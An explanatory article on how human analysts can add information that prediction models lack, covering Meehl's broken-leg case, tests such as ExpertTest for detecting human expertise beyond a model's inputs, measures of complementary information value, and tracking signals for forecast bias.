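# How human analysts watch prediction models for influences the models cannot see

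## What does a prediction model miss, and when should a person step in?

A prediction model is an automated procedure that turns recorded inputs into a prediction. It can be as small as a points score that a clerk adds up by hand or as large as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Retailers use models to forecast sales, hospitals to estimate which patients are at risk, and parole boards to estimate who will reoffend. In many of these places, a person reviews the prediction before anyone acts on it and has the authority to change it. "Analyst" here means that person, whatever their job title (planner, caseworker, duty forecaster).

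Analysts are useful because every model has a limited scope, meaning the set of inputs it takes into account. For example, the American property website Zillow publishes an automated estimate of a home's market value, called the Zestimate. Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* lists its inputs as public records, the listing databases that estate agents share, and details that users submit. Half of all estimates for homes on the market are within 1.80% of the eventual sale price. For homes off the market the figure is 7.21%, presumably in part because those homes have not been described in a recent listing. The Close's *Zillow Estimates Guide* explains that the estimate may be too low if the owner puts in a new kitchen or finishes the basement and neither the public records nor the listing data mention it. A neighbour who has seen the improvements could correct the estimate.

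The new kitchen is an example of outside information, which is anything that helps predict the outcome and that the model does not take into account. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates an outcome Y from a set of features X. Other features Z also influence Y, but the model does not have them. Machine-learning researchers call these features unobservables, and other papers use the terms private information or side information. The term "unobservables" is a little misleading, because an analyst can observe some of Z. The rest, such as a buyer's secret resolve to outbid everyone, is hidden from even a vigilant analyst.

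### How an influence escapes the model

Some influences are too rare for a prediction model to learn. A statistical procedure can learn a feature's effect only from cases that have the feature, and an event that occurs in one case in a thousand will be absent from nearly half of all samples of 750 cases. One or two instances would hardly help, because nobody could distinguish their effect from chance. House-price models have a mild version of this problem. Zillow's *The Zestimate Explained* says that the estimate is less accurate where few homes have sold recently, and that the model leaves out the custom features common in luxury homes.

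Other influences are common, and people know about them, but nobody records them. Holstein and colleagues describe staff at child maltreatment hotlines who work with a model that draws on administrative data about the child and the family. Only the call worker hears what the caller says. Much of this knowledge is hard to record, because a form leaves out the context that made the observation useful. Other information is recorded, but in a database the model doesn't use. For example, a model may use EEG signals (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest, while the physician also has the patient's other test results.

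Unrecorded knowledge also causes problems in the data developers use to train the model. A hotline has investigation results only for calls that workers decided to pass on. If workers chose those calls partly for reasons absent from the records, the calls in the training data differ from the others in ways the developers cannot measure. Statistical corrections exist, but Holstein and colleagues point out that they assume people observed nothing the model lacks, an assumption that is in doubt here.

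A record may also arrive too late. Suppose builders finish a new kitchen in April, the house sells in June, and the permit reaches the public record in September. Until September, the model's estimate is for a house with the old kitchen, and an analyst who knows about the new one can improve the estimate by raising it. After that, raising it would count the kitchen twice.

A model can also fail because the link between its inputs and the outcome changes, even when every input is present and correct. A model fitted when mortgage rates were low will tend to overprice houses after rates jump, even if its data on each house is correct. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because accuracy decays, which their engineers call staleness, whereas medical risk scores may stay the same for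 decades although they become ineffective within years. An analyst who notices such a change has outside information that applies to every case, but may not know how large a correction to make. Recht adds that when new cases bear no resemblance to past experience, the human expert is as stuck as the statistician.

An analyst may also disagree with a model without having any fact that it lacks. For example, both may have a house's floor area, street and year of construction, but the analyst thinks the street deserves more weight. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses an account of joint prediction based on information asymmetry, where one party has facts that the other lacks, and capability asymmetry, where one party makes better use of the same facts. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) also lists a difference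 in inputs as a source of complementarity, which means that person and model together predict better than either alone. In its simulations, a "human" and a "machine" each learned a linear rule from their own set of features. The more features they shared, the less they gained from combining their predictions within each case.

An analyst who only interprets the same inputs differently is attempting the task the model was fitted to do, and decades of comparisons suggest that the analyst will seldom do it better. An analyst who has a fact the model lacks is in a different position, and the best-known account of it is seventy years old.

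### The professor's broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how a person will behave. In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs up the case mentally, while statistical (or actuarial) prediction uses a rule based on past frequencies.

Many psychologists thought the second way illegitimate in principle. Recht recalls a 1942 passage, quoted by Meehl, in which Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He either will or won't, depending on the pattern of his own life. In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be worthless too. Meehl agreed that cases are unique, but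 his view was closer to Hill's.

Meehl used the broken leg example to concede a point to defenders of human judgment. In Recht's retelling, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, so the probability falls to almost nothing. Meehl's 1957 article, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", gives more detail. A sociologist's equation puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight at .90. The sociologist fitted the equation on 500 cases and checked it on 250 more, but none involved a broken leg, so the equation has no term for one. When the family doctor mentions that the professor has broken his leg, the sociologist rightly abandons the .90 at once.

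Meehl found four reasons why this is so easy. First, the fracture is an objective fact that anyone can check by looking at the cast. Second, its link to the outcome is close to perfect. Third, it does not interact with other factors. It keeps the film lover at home as surely as the man who goes out of habit, so nobody needs to work out how it combines with the terms already in the equation. Fourth, the inference requires no doubtful theory, since people can accept it whatever they think of Freud. A person can also be right about a broken leg when none occurred in the data, because broken legs belong to a larger class, disabling injuries, that everybody has experience with.

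Writers on prediction now speak of a broken-leg case whenever a rare, plain fact outside the model's scope makes its prediction clearly wrong.

Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones, for whom a formula gives a .75 chance of success. Suppose a clinician who has got to know Jones expects failure. The clinician is relying on an impression of Jones's personality, which a colleague might not share. That impression is only loosely linked to the outcome. It may mean one thing in an anxious patient and another in a calm one, and predicting from it depends on a theory about which psychologists disagree. The clinician may still be right about Jones, but has no evidence as clear as the professor's plaster cast. Meehl thought people should override the formula in such cases "very, very seldom".

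### How many exceptions can there be?

His warning that clinicians must not claim exceptions too often rests on arithmetic. If 100 patients like Jones all score .75 and the formula is accurate for the group, 75 will succeed and 25 will fail. Predicting success for all of them gives 75 correct predictions. If a clinician picks out *n* of them as exceptions and predicts that they will fail, the clinician does better than the formula only if more than half of those *n* patients do fail.

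Suppose the clinician is fairly good at this, and only 40% of the chosen patients succeed. Then 60% of them fail. The whole group contains only 25 failures, so

0.60 × *n* ≤ 25, which gives *n* ≤ 41.7.

A clinician with this record can therefore claim at most about 42 exceptions in 100, and can reach 42 only by catching every single failure in the group. Anyone who claims more than that has a worse record than 60%, whatever he or she believes. The same sum works for other success rates:

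| Share of the "exceptions" who succeed after all | Most exceptions possible in 100 patients | Correct predictions out of 100 at that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 100 |
| 20% | 31 | 94 |
| 40% | 42 | 83 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |

A clinician who overrides the formula for half of these patients can at best match its accuracy, and one who overrides it more often will do worse. If the clinician overrides it for 60 of 100 patients, at least 35 of those 60 will succeed, so at most 65 predictions can be correct. The limit on overrides falls as the formula's probability rises. At the professor's .90, only ten patients in a hundred fail, so more than 20 overrides will always reduce accuracy.

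These are upper limits, and ordinary practice will fall well below them. If the same fairly good clinician names ten exceptions, and six fail as predicted while four succeed, the number of correct predictions rises from 75 to 77. Few clinics would notice a gain that small unless someone was counting.

### What the comparisons compare

In the oldest study that Recht takes from Meehl's book, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a parole score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. He published the score, for Illinois prisoners, in 1928. It added up 21 factors, each counted as 0 or 1, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. For predictions that a man was unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time,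 and the score 86%. For predictions that a man was likely to violate it, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the score 51%. The score also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954. By 1957 he had counted 27, and clinicians did not predict better than the statistics in any of them. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. According to Recht's summary, the mechanical method was better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, using 67 studies from 56 years. In its most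 stringent sample, with 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52% of these, the two were about equal in 38%, and the clinician did better in 10%.

Results in medicine are less lopsided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that rules for diagnosing disease have rarely beaten doctors' own judgement. It attributes the differences mostly to thresholds, since whoever needs less evidence to call a patient ill misses fewer diagnoses but also calls more healthy people ill. Part of the explanation may also be that a doctor at the bedside usually observes more than the few items in a rule, though a comparison of overall results cannot show this.

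The same difficulty runs through the whole literature. Meehl's question, as Recht restates it, concerns a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data, which the clinician and the formula share. Recht shows why a formula is so hard to beat on those terms. All cases with the same recorded data *x* must receive the same prediction, and the judge goes by the average score. Let *q* be the share of the cases with data *x* in which the event happened. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average error for the group is then

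*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best possible prediction is the group's own frequency. As long as the future resembles the past, a well-kept table of frequencies comes close to it, and a clinician with the same data can at most do as well.

If the person knows one more fact, *z*, the argument for the formula no longer holds. The best prediction is then the frequency among cases that share both *x* and *z*. For Fridays on which the professor has a broken leg, that frequency is about zero instead of .90.

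However, such an improvement barely changes an average score. Say the professor has a broken leg on one Friday in 500. A forecaster who stays at .90 throughout has an average Brier score of about .0914, where lower is better. Another who changes the forecast only for the Friday with the broken leg scores about .0898. A few hundred cases would be too few to tell the two forecasters apart, and might not include the broken leg at all.

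The meta-analyses provide strong evidence about people who combine the same data in their heads, but weak evidence about people who know a relevant fact that the formula lacks. They do not show that such people do well. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the amount of information available to the clinicians and to the formulas, but a clinician with more information does not necessarily have a relevant fact that the formula lacks. Finding out whether people know something useful beyond the model takes a different statistical test, which checks whether their judgements are related to the outcome after accounting for the model's inputs.

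### Keeping score of the exceptions

In the last paragraph of his 1954 book, Meehl proposed a way to test clinicians who insist that "this one is different". Clinicians would say so and state how sure they were, and someone would count how often they were right when they made that claim. If their success rate in those cases was still lower than the table's, Meehl advised ignoring them, and he closed with the line that "always the actuary will have the final word".

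Under the proposal, the clinician does not have to explain the hunch. A clinician who cannot say what is odd about Jones may still have noticed something real, and if so, the count will show it in time. The exceptions do not have to be alike either. One may be a fracture and the next a death in the family, and both count towards the clinician's record of finding exceptions. The clinician has to write down each prediction, along with the formula's figure for the same case, before the outcome is known, because people remember their correct hunches better than their wrong ones.

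A careful clinician rarely overrides the model, so the record of overrides grows slowly. Twelve correct calls out of twenty are weak evidence of skill, because coin tosses would get at least twelve right about a quarter of the time.

Later research has examined whether clinicians who are surer are also more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in judgements such as diagnoses or the risk of violence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was .15 (confidence interval .06 to .24). The meta-analysis presents this as better than scholars had assumed, and it does mean that a clinician's confidence carries some information. But a correlation of .15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy, which is very little to weigh against a formula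 score of .75.

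## How can one test whether people know something the model does not?

Meehl's count of exceptions takes years, but most organisations already have records of past cases that show the model's inputs, the expert's prediction and the outcome. Comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's on these records does not settle whether the expert knows anything the model does not.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with an invented example. The outcome is the sum of three parts:

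*Y* = *X* + *U* + *ε*₁

Here *X* is on record, *U* matters just as directly but is not on record (like the new kitchen), and *ε*₁ is chance. The model has only *X* and makes the best possible use of it, so its prediction is simply *X*. The expert knows about both *X* and *U*, but notices only whether each is above or below average, and is a little erratic as well. The expert's prediction, written *Ŷ*, is

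*Ŷ* = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + *ε*₂

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, and *ε*₂ is the expert's inconsistency. Alur and colleagues let *X* vary evenly between −2 and 2 and *U* between −1 and 1, and gave both noise terms a variance of 1. In their simulations the model's mean squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Even after they rescaled the expert's predictions in the most favourable way, the error was 1.92.

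Another expert knows nothing about *U* and predicts sign(*X*) + *ε*₂. With the same numbers, this expert's error is also 2.67, because the informed expert's crude guess at *U* adds as much error by overshooting as it removes. Both experts are much less accurate than the model, but the informed expert's predictions can still improve the model's. Adding a quarter of the difference between *Ŷ* and sign(*X*) to the model's prediction, *X*, reduces the error from 1.33 to about 1.21. Doing the same with the ignorant expert's predictions raises it to about 1.40.

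### Swapping predictions between look-alikes

To tell such experts apart, Alur and colleagues test a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that the expert adds nothing. In words, it is that once the model's inputs are known, the expert's prediction is independent of the outcome. In symbols:

*H*₀: *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

If this hypothesis is true, someone who already has the inputs learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing the expert's prediction. It is true if *U* has no effect on the outcome, or if the expert cannot perceive *U* or ignores it. It is false if something outside the model's inputs is related to both the prediction and the outcome. Because the hypothesis is not about any particular model, rejecting it means the expert could add something to every model limited to those inputs, including models that nobody has built yet. An organisation that only cares about its present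 model can replace *X* with that model's prediction.

The test is called ExpertTest, and it works as follows.

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's total error on the paired cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the one meant for the other.
4. Calculate the total error again.
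5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000, and count how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If the expert uses nothing beyond *X*, two cases with the same *X* could just as easily have received each other's predictions. The real predictions are then equivalent to one more random shuffle, so they are unlikely to rank near the top. If only 1% of the shuffles do at least as well as the real predictions, the expert either used something else or was very lucky. That percentage is the test's p-value, apart from a tiny correction for the number of shuffles.

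Suppose an appraiser has visited six pairs of houses. The two houses in each pair have the same floor area, street and year of construction, which are the model's only inputs. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Pair | Sale prices | Appraiser's estimates | Squared error | Squared error after a swap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310, 290 | 350, 330 | 3,200 | 4,000 | +800 |
| B | 420, 390 | 440, 430 | 2,000 | 2,600 | +600 |
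| C | 250, 220 | 280, 260 | 2,500 | 3,700 | +1,200 |
| D | 510, 500 | 530, 550 | 2,900 | 2,500 | −400 |
| E | 380, 340 | 410, 380 | 2,500 | 4,900 | +2,400 |
| F | 280, 265 | 310, 290 | 1,525 | 2,125 | +600 |

Six pairs have only 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements, so it is easy to check them all instead of tossing coins. Just one other arrangement, the one that swaps only pair D, has a total error as low as the real one. Counting the real one, that makes two in 64, or about 3%, which is fair evidence that the appraiser noticed something inside the houses.

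The appraiser is nevertheless a poor forecaster, who overestimates all twelve prices. A model that predicted the midpoint of each pair would have about a seventh of the appraiser's squared error. This doesn't affect the test, because a swap changes the squared error of a pair by exactly

2(*y*₁ − *y*₂)(*ŷ*₁ − *ŷ*₂),

which is positive whenever the appraiser gave the higher estimate to the house that sold for more. What counts is whether the expert puts look-alike cases in the right order, and by how much. An expert whose estimates are all $50,000 too high gets the same result as one whose estimates are centred correctly.

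### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, published in 2000, which uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, and runs from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

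The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would come to harm or need urgent treatment. They counted an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

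| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes among which the patient was admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' 55% is not as bad as it looks, because sending home a patient who is bleeding dangerously is much worse than filling a bed unnecessarily. At the same 99% level of caution, the doctors did slightly better than the score. But a hospital willing to miss one or two more patients in a hundred could have admitted noticeably fewer people by following the score. Someone who looked only at the share of correct decisions might well conclude that the doctors were unnecessary.

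ExpertTest, by contrast, gave evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine inputs. When outcomes and decisions are both yes-or-no, swapping the decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only if one patient had an adverse outcome and the other did not, and the doctors admitted one and sent the other home. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, 44 were of this kind. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome, and in two they had admitted the patient without one. None of the 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions, so the p-value was below .001. The result does not depend on how one weighs a missed bleed against an unnecessary admission, because each such swap adds or removes one error of each kind.

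So the doctors apparently had information that the nine inputs lacked. For example, they may have asked whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not included in the score. No model restricted to the nine inputs could make up for this missing information, but a model with access to the patient's prescriptions might. The test cannot distinguish a doctor's subtle impression from a fact that a wider database would have contained.

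### When the decision affects the outcome

The 42 pairs have another possible explanation. A patient who goes home cannot have an urgent procedure in hospital that day. Some admitted patients who had a procedure might have recovered at home without one, and would then have counted as having no adverse outcome. To that extent, admission itself makes a recorded adverse outcome more likely, and the doctors would appear to know more than they did.

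Alur and colleagues point out that an emergency doctor decides on admission while a specialist in digestive diseases usually decides on the procedure, which reduces the problem. Some of the problem remains, because the specialist can operate only on patients who are in the hospital. The researchers could also observe a return visit only if the patient came back to the same hospital system, so they counted anyone who went elsewhere as a correct discharge. The records do not show how many of the 42 pairs came about in these ways, so the p-value overstates how certain the conclusion is.

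Acting on a correct prediction can also hide real knowledge from the data. If a doctor correctly foresees that a patient will deteriorate and treats the patient in time, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Alur and colleagues say that their method does not deal with predictions that change the outcome. It suits weather forecasts and many diagnoses better, because they don't change what they describe.

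Some outcomes are missing, as with the hotline calls that workers did not pass on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem, known as selective labels, among defendants who stay in jail until trial and applicants whom a bank turns down. ExpertTest is of little use on such records. If the bank knows only the outcomes of approved loans, the loan officer's decision is the same in every usable case, so swapping decisions between cases changes nothing. The officer may be an excellent judge of borrowers, but showing this would require knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

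### Groups that a model cannot divide

The test also needs pairs of cases with identical inputs, which become rare as the number of inputs grows. If the pairs are only similar, an expert with no outside information can pass. Suppose one house in a pair is slightly larger. The appraiser gives it a higher estimate for that reason alone, and it sells for more, so swapping the two estimates increases the error. In one simulation by Alur and colleagues, the expert used only the three recorded inputs, so the test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time. When the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, it gave one every time.

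Using only the closest pairs avoids this but leaves less evidence. In their simulations, 150 perfect pairs are enough to detect, four times out of five, an expert who orders 60% of the pairs correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert has to order about 75% correctly to be detected as often. A small organisation therefore learns little about its analysts from a negative result.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace look-alike pairs with larger groups. They start by choosing a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, that an organisation could realistically use. They call a group of cases *S* indistinguishable if no model *f* in that class is of much use for telling the cases in it apart. Formally, for every *f*,

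|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*,

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and *α* is a small number. The cases in a group need not be identical. They may differ in many recorded ways, as long as no model in the class can use those differences to predict the outcome. The researchers divide all cases into groups of this kind, and a learning procedure from earlier work can find such a division for many classes of models.

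Within each group, they then fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. If the judgement is unrelated to the outcome in some group, the line is flat, and everyone in that group receives the group's average. If it is related, the line has a slope, and the expert's opinion moves the prediction. The method therefore uses human judgement only where past cases show that it helps. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that in every group *k*

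error of the line + 4 Cov*ₖ*(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2*α*.

The factor of 4 arises because fitting a line reduces the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the expert's predictions, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. With a covariance of 0.1, for example, the expert's judgement reduces the squared error in that group by at least 0.04, apart from the small allowance for *α*.

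The researchers tested the idea on photographs of groups who had just attempted an "escape room", a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. The task was to judge whether each group had succeeded. A model given 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time. Volunteers who looked at the photo itself were right 67.3% of the time at best. Yet within each set of photos that the model could not tell apart, the volunteers' answers were related to the outcome. They may have been reading faces or posture, which were not among the features the researchers described.

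Another test compared three radiologists with eight models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The models all dated from 2021 or earlier and had done well in a public competition. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models gave a positive diagnosis for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so they could not distinguish the sick patients from the healthy ones in this group. The radiologists could to some extent, correctly clearing between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients while missing between 7% and 27% of the sick ones.

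That is weaker evidence of outside information than the photographs provide, because the radiologists had only the same X-ray as the models. They were apparently using it better, which a later model might also learn to do. In addition, the diagnosis counted as correct was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share habits of reading X-rays that the models lack, they will tend to agree with that vote even where it is wrong.

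The bleeding patients show how detecting doctors' extra knowledge differs from using it to improve predictions. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the same hospital data, using 2,893 of the patients to form the groups. Sorting them by the nine inputs produced 669 sets of matching patients, most too small to analyse. The new method, applied to small decision trees, reduced these to seven groups. Among the remaining 724 patients, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcome within groups.

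However, adding the doctors' judgement hardly improved the predictions. The mean squared error was 0.1362 with it and 0.1442 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then considered rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor. One rule consulted doctors in only one group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who turned out not to need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors, and 97.4% of those who did need it. The guidelines require at least 99%, so the researchers caution that this rule may be unsuitable for real patients. They also compared 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so a rule that stands out among them will probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

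### How much is the extra information worth?

A p-value indicates whether people know something the model does not, but not how useful that knowledge is. With enough cases, even trivial knowledge will produce a tiny p-value. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures usefulness by how much the information could improve decisions.

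They use the example of choosing whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet and 50 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone with no other information should always leave the umbrella at home, and will lose 3,000 points. A model then predicts rain on 40 days, of which 24 are wet, and no rain on the other 60, of which six are wet. Someone who follows the model loses 800 points for carrying an umbrella on 16 dry days and 600 for getting wet on six days, or 1,400 in total, so the model's information is worth 1,600 points.

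Next, a person looks at the sky. The sky is black on ten of the 60 days for which the model predicts no rain, and it rains on five of those ten. Taking the umbrella on all ten days as well reduces the total loss to 1,150 points, which is 250 points less than with the model alone.

Guo and colleagues call this the agent-complementary information value. If *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, *D* the predictions or decisions already available and *V* the new information, it is

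ACIV(*V*; *D*) = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*).

*D* can be the model's predictions and *V* a person's judgement, or the other way round. In practice, researchers estimate *R* by training one predictor with the new information and another without it, then comparing the payoffs of the decisions based on each. Information that never changes a decision has no value on this measure. With these costs, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in three. A glance at the sky that moves the chance from 60% to 50% therefore has no value, although it would count as knowledge in ExpertTest.

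Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays and found that radiologists' written reports and each of five image models contained information the other lacked. Here the outcome came from blood tests, so the radiologists had no advantage from agreeing with their colleagues.

The measure gives the most that anybody could gain from the information, and people often gain much less. In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. The two models used were almost equally accurate, but one also used inputs that the participants could not interpret, so it had more than twice as much to add to their own judgement. That model reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, while the other reduced it by 5.96. When the screen also highlighted the inputs that complemented human judgement,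 the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points, respectively.

Guo and colleagues found a larger loss in data that other researchers published in 2022, from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. With the value of all the available information set at 100%, the model's predictions alone contained about 65%, unaided human judgements about 15%, and judgements made after seeing the model's prediction only about 30%. People therefore lost much of the information in the model's prediction when they formed their final opinion. Poorly scaled answers cannot explain this loss, because the measure assumes an ideal reader who corrects for them.

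In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since trained a language model to point out what existing decisions have missed, using the value of complementary information as the reward. Pointing it out may not be enough, because people can misread a model's signal or give it too much or too little weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied decision-makers who are unsure how good their own information is compared with the model's. They proved that if the model tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, some ways of combining the two are guaranteed to improve the expected result.

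## How do analysts notice an influence the model cannot see?

Meehl's sociologist learned about the broken leg because the family doctor happened to mention it. Organisations cannot count on such luck, so their analysts have to search for influences the model misses. They can look for something in the world that might affect the outcome, then check whether the model already takes it into account. They can also start with the model's record of errors and work back to a cause.

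Analysts can look for influences the model cannot see by checking the situation itself. A supermarket planner might keep a calendar of school holidays, football finals and roadworks, read the local papers and phone the largest customers. A nurse looks at the patient, and a surveyor visits the site. Holstein and colleagues describe field studies in which teachers compared what an AI system told them about their students with the students' body language and with what the students said they found difficult. In many cases, the teachers then interpreted the system's recommendation differently or decided that it did not fit the situation. Analysts can use this method before an influence takes effect. For example, a planner who hears on Monday that the road outside a shop will close on Friday can still lower Friday's forecast.

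Analysts often find it easier to notice an influence than to find out whether the model already accounts for it. Call screeners at a child maltreatment hotline told interviewers that they were unsure which information their model had. Even a complete list of inputs may not be enough to tell, because the listed inputs can carry the same information as one that was left out. Holstein and colleagues built a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, that left out the type of heating. Heating was among the best single predictors of price, yet including it raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other inputs already carried most of the same information. Including a rating of the house's materials and finish raised accuracy by 6.2 points. An analyst can therefore add information by adjusting an estimate for shoddy materials, but adjusting it for old-fashioned heating would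 probably count the same weakness twice.

### Working back from the errors

If a model's errors keep falling on the same side, it is probably missing something. Business forecasters have a standard alarm for this, the tracking signal, which divides the cumulative error by the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

tracking signal = sum of the errors / MAD

Each error is the actual value minus the forecast, and the MAD is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.

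Suppose a bakery sells 10, 12, 9 and 11 more loaves than its model forecast on four consecutive days. The cumulative error is 42, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) is 42 / 4 = 10.5, and the tracking signal is 42 / 10.5 = 4. If the errors had alternated in sign (+10, −12, +9, −11), the cumulative error would be −4 and the signal about −0.4. Hawkes Learning's *Forecast Accuracy*, a textbook chapter, treats a signal above +4 or below −4 as evidence of bias. The bakery's signal is exactly at the limit, and a fifth forecast that was too low would raise it to 5. The chapter also recommends acting when the signal rises or falls steadily for a long time.

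A signal of 4 after four days is weaker evidence than it looks. When all the errors have the same sign, the signal equals the number of forecasts, so four misses of one loaf each would also give 4. It measures how persistent the errors are, regardless of their size. Four errors in the same direction can also occur by chance, just as four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Over a long series, even an unbiased model's cumulative error can drift far from zero. If its errors follow a bell curve, the signal has roughly a 30% chance of being beyond ±4 after ten forecasts. One remedy is to give recent errors more weight. A version that D. W. Trigg published in 1964 does this in both the numerator and the denominator, which keeps the signal between −1 and +1. Planners rarely calculate the signal themselves. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* describes software that calculates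 it and compares it with a limit stored for each article.

Tracking signals detect lasting influences well but single events poorly. In an example from Hawkes Learning, the fourth of six forecasts is 13 units too low, and the others are all within five units of the actual values. The signal rises to 3.1 and then falls back to 1.4 without reaching the limit. A broken-leg case produces the same pattern of one large error followed by a return to normal. Analysts have to investigate such errors one at a time. The explanation comes too late for that forecast, but it may help the next year if the cause was, say, an annual fair.

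The alarm shows the direction of the bias but not its cause. Sorting the errors by shop, product and weekday can narrow the search. If only one bakery sells more than expected, and only from Monday to Friday, someone should visit the street to check for a possible cause, such as a new office block.

An outside influence is harder to notice when the model adapts to its own recent errors. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated factories and aircraft, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Similarly, a sales model that keeps adjusting towards recent sales will include the bakery's extra ten loaves in its forecasts within a few weeks. The forecasts will then look right again, so nobody will learn about the office block until it empties in August.

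### When the inputs look normal

Analysts can't compute a tracking signal until they know the outcomes. A bakery has them by the evening, but other businesses wait much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. While they wait, companies try to detect problems by monitoring the model's inputs. The software compares, say, the incomes of this month's loan applicants with those from a reference period and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much.

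Such an alarm cannot detect an influence that was never an input. Suppose an airport reroutes its planes over a suburb. The houses for sale there have the same floor areas, streets and years of construction as before, so the alarm does not go off. An alarm on the model's estimates would not go off either, because the model calculates them from those same inputs. Residents notice the planes on the first morning, but the drop in house prices becomes visible only when sales go through.

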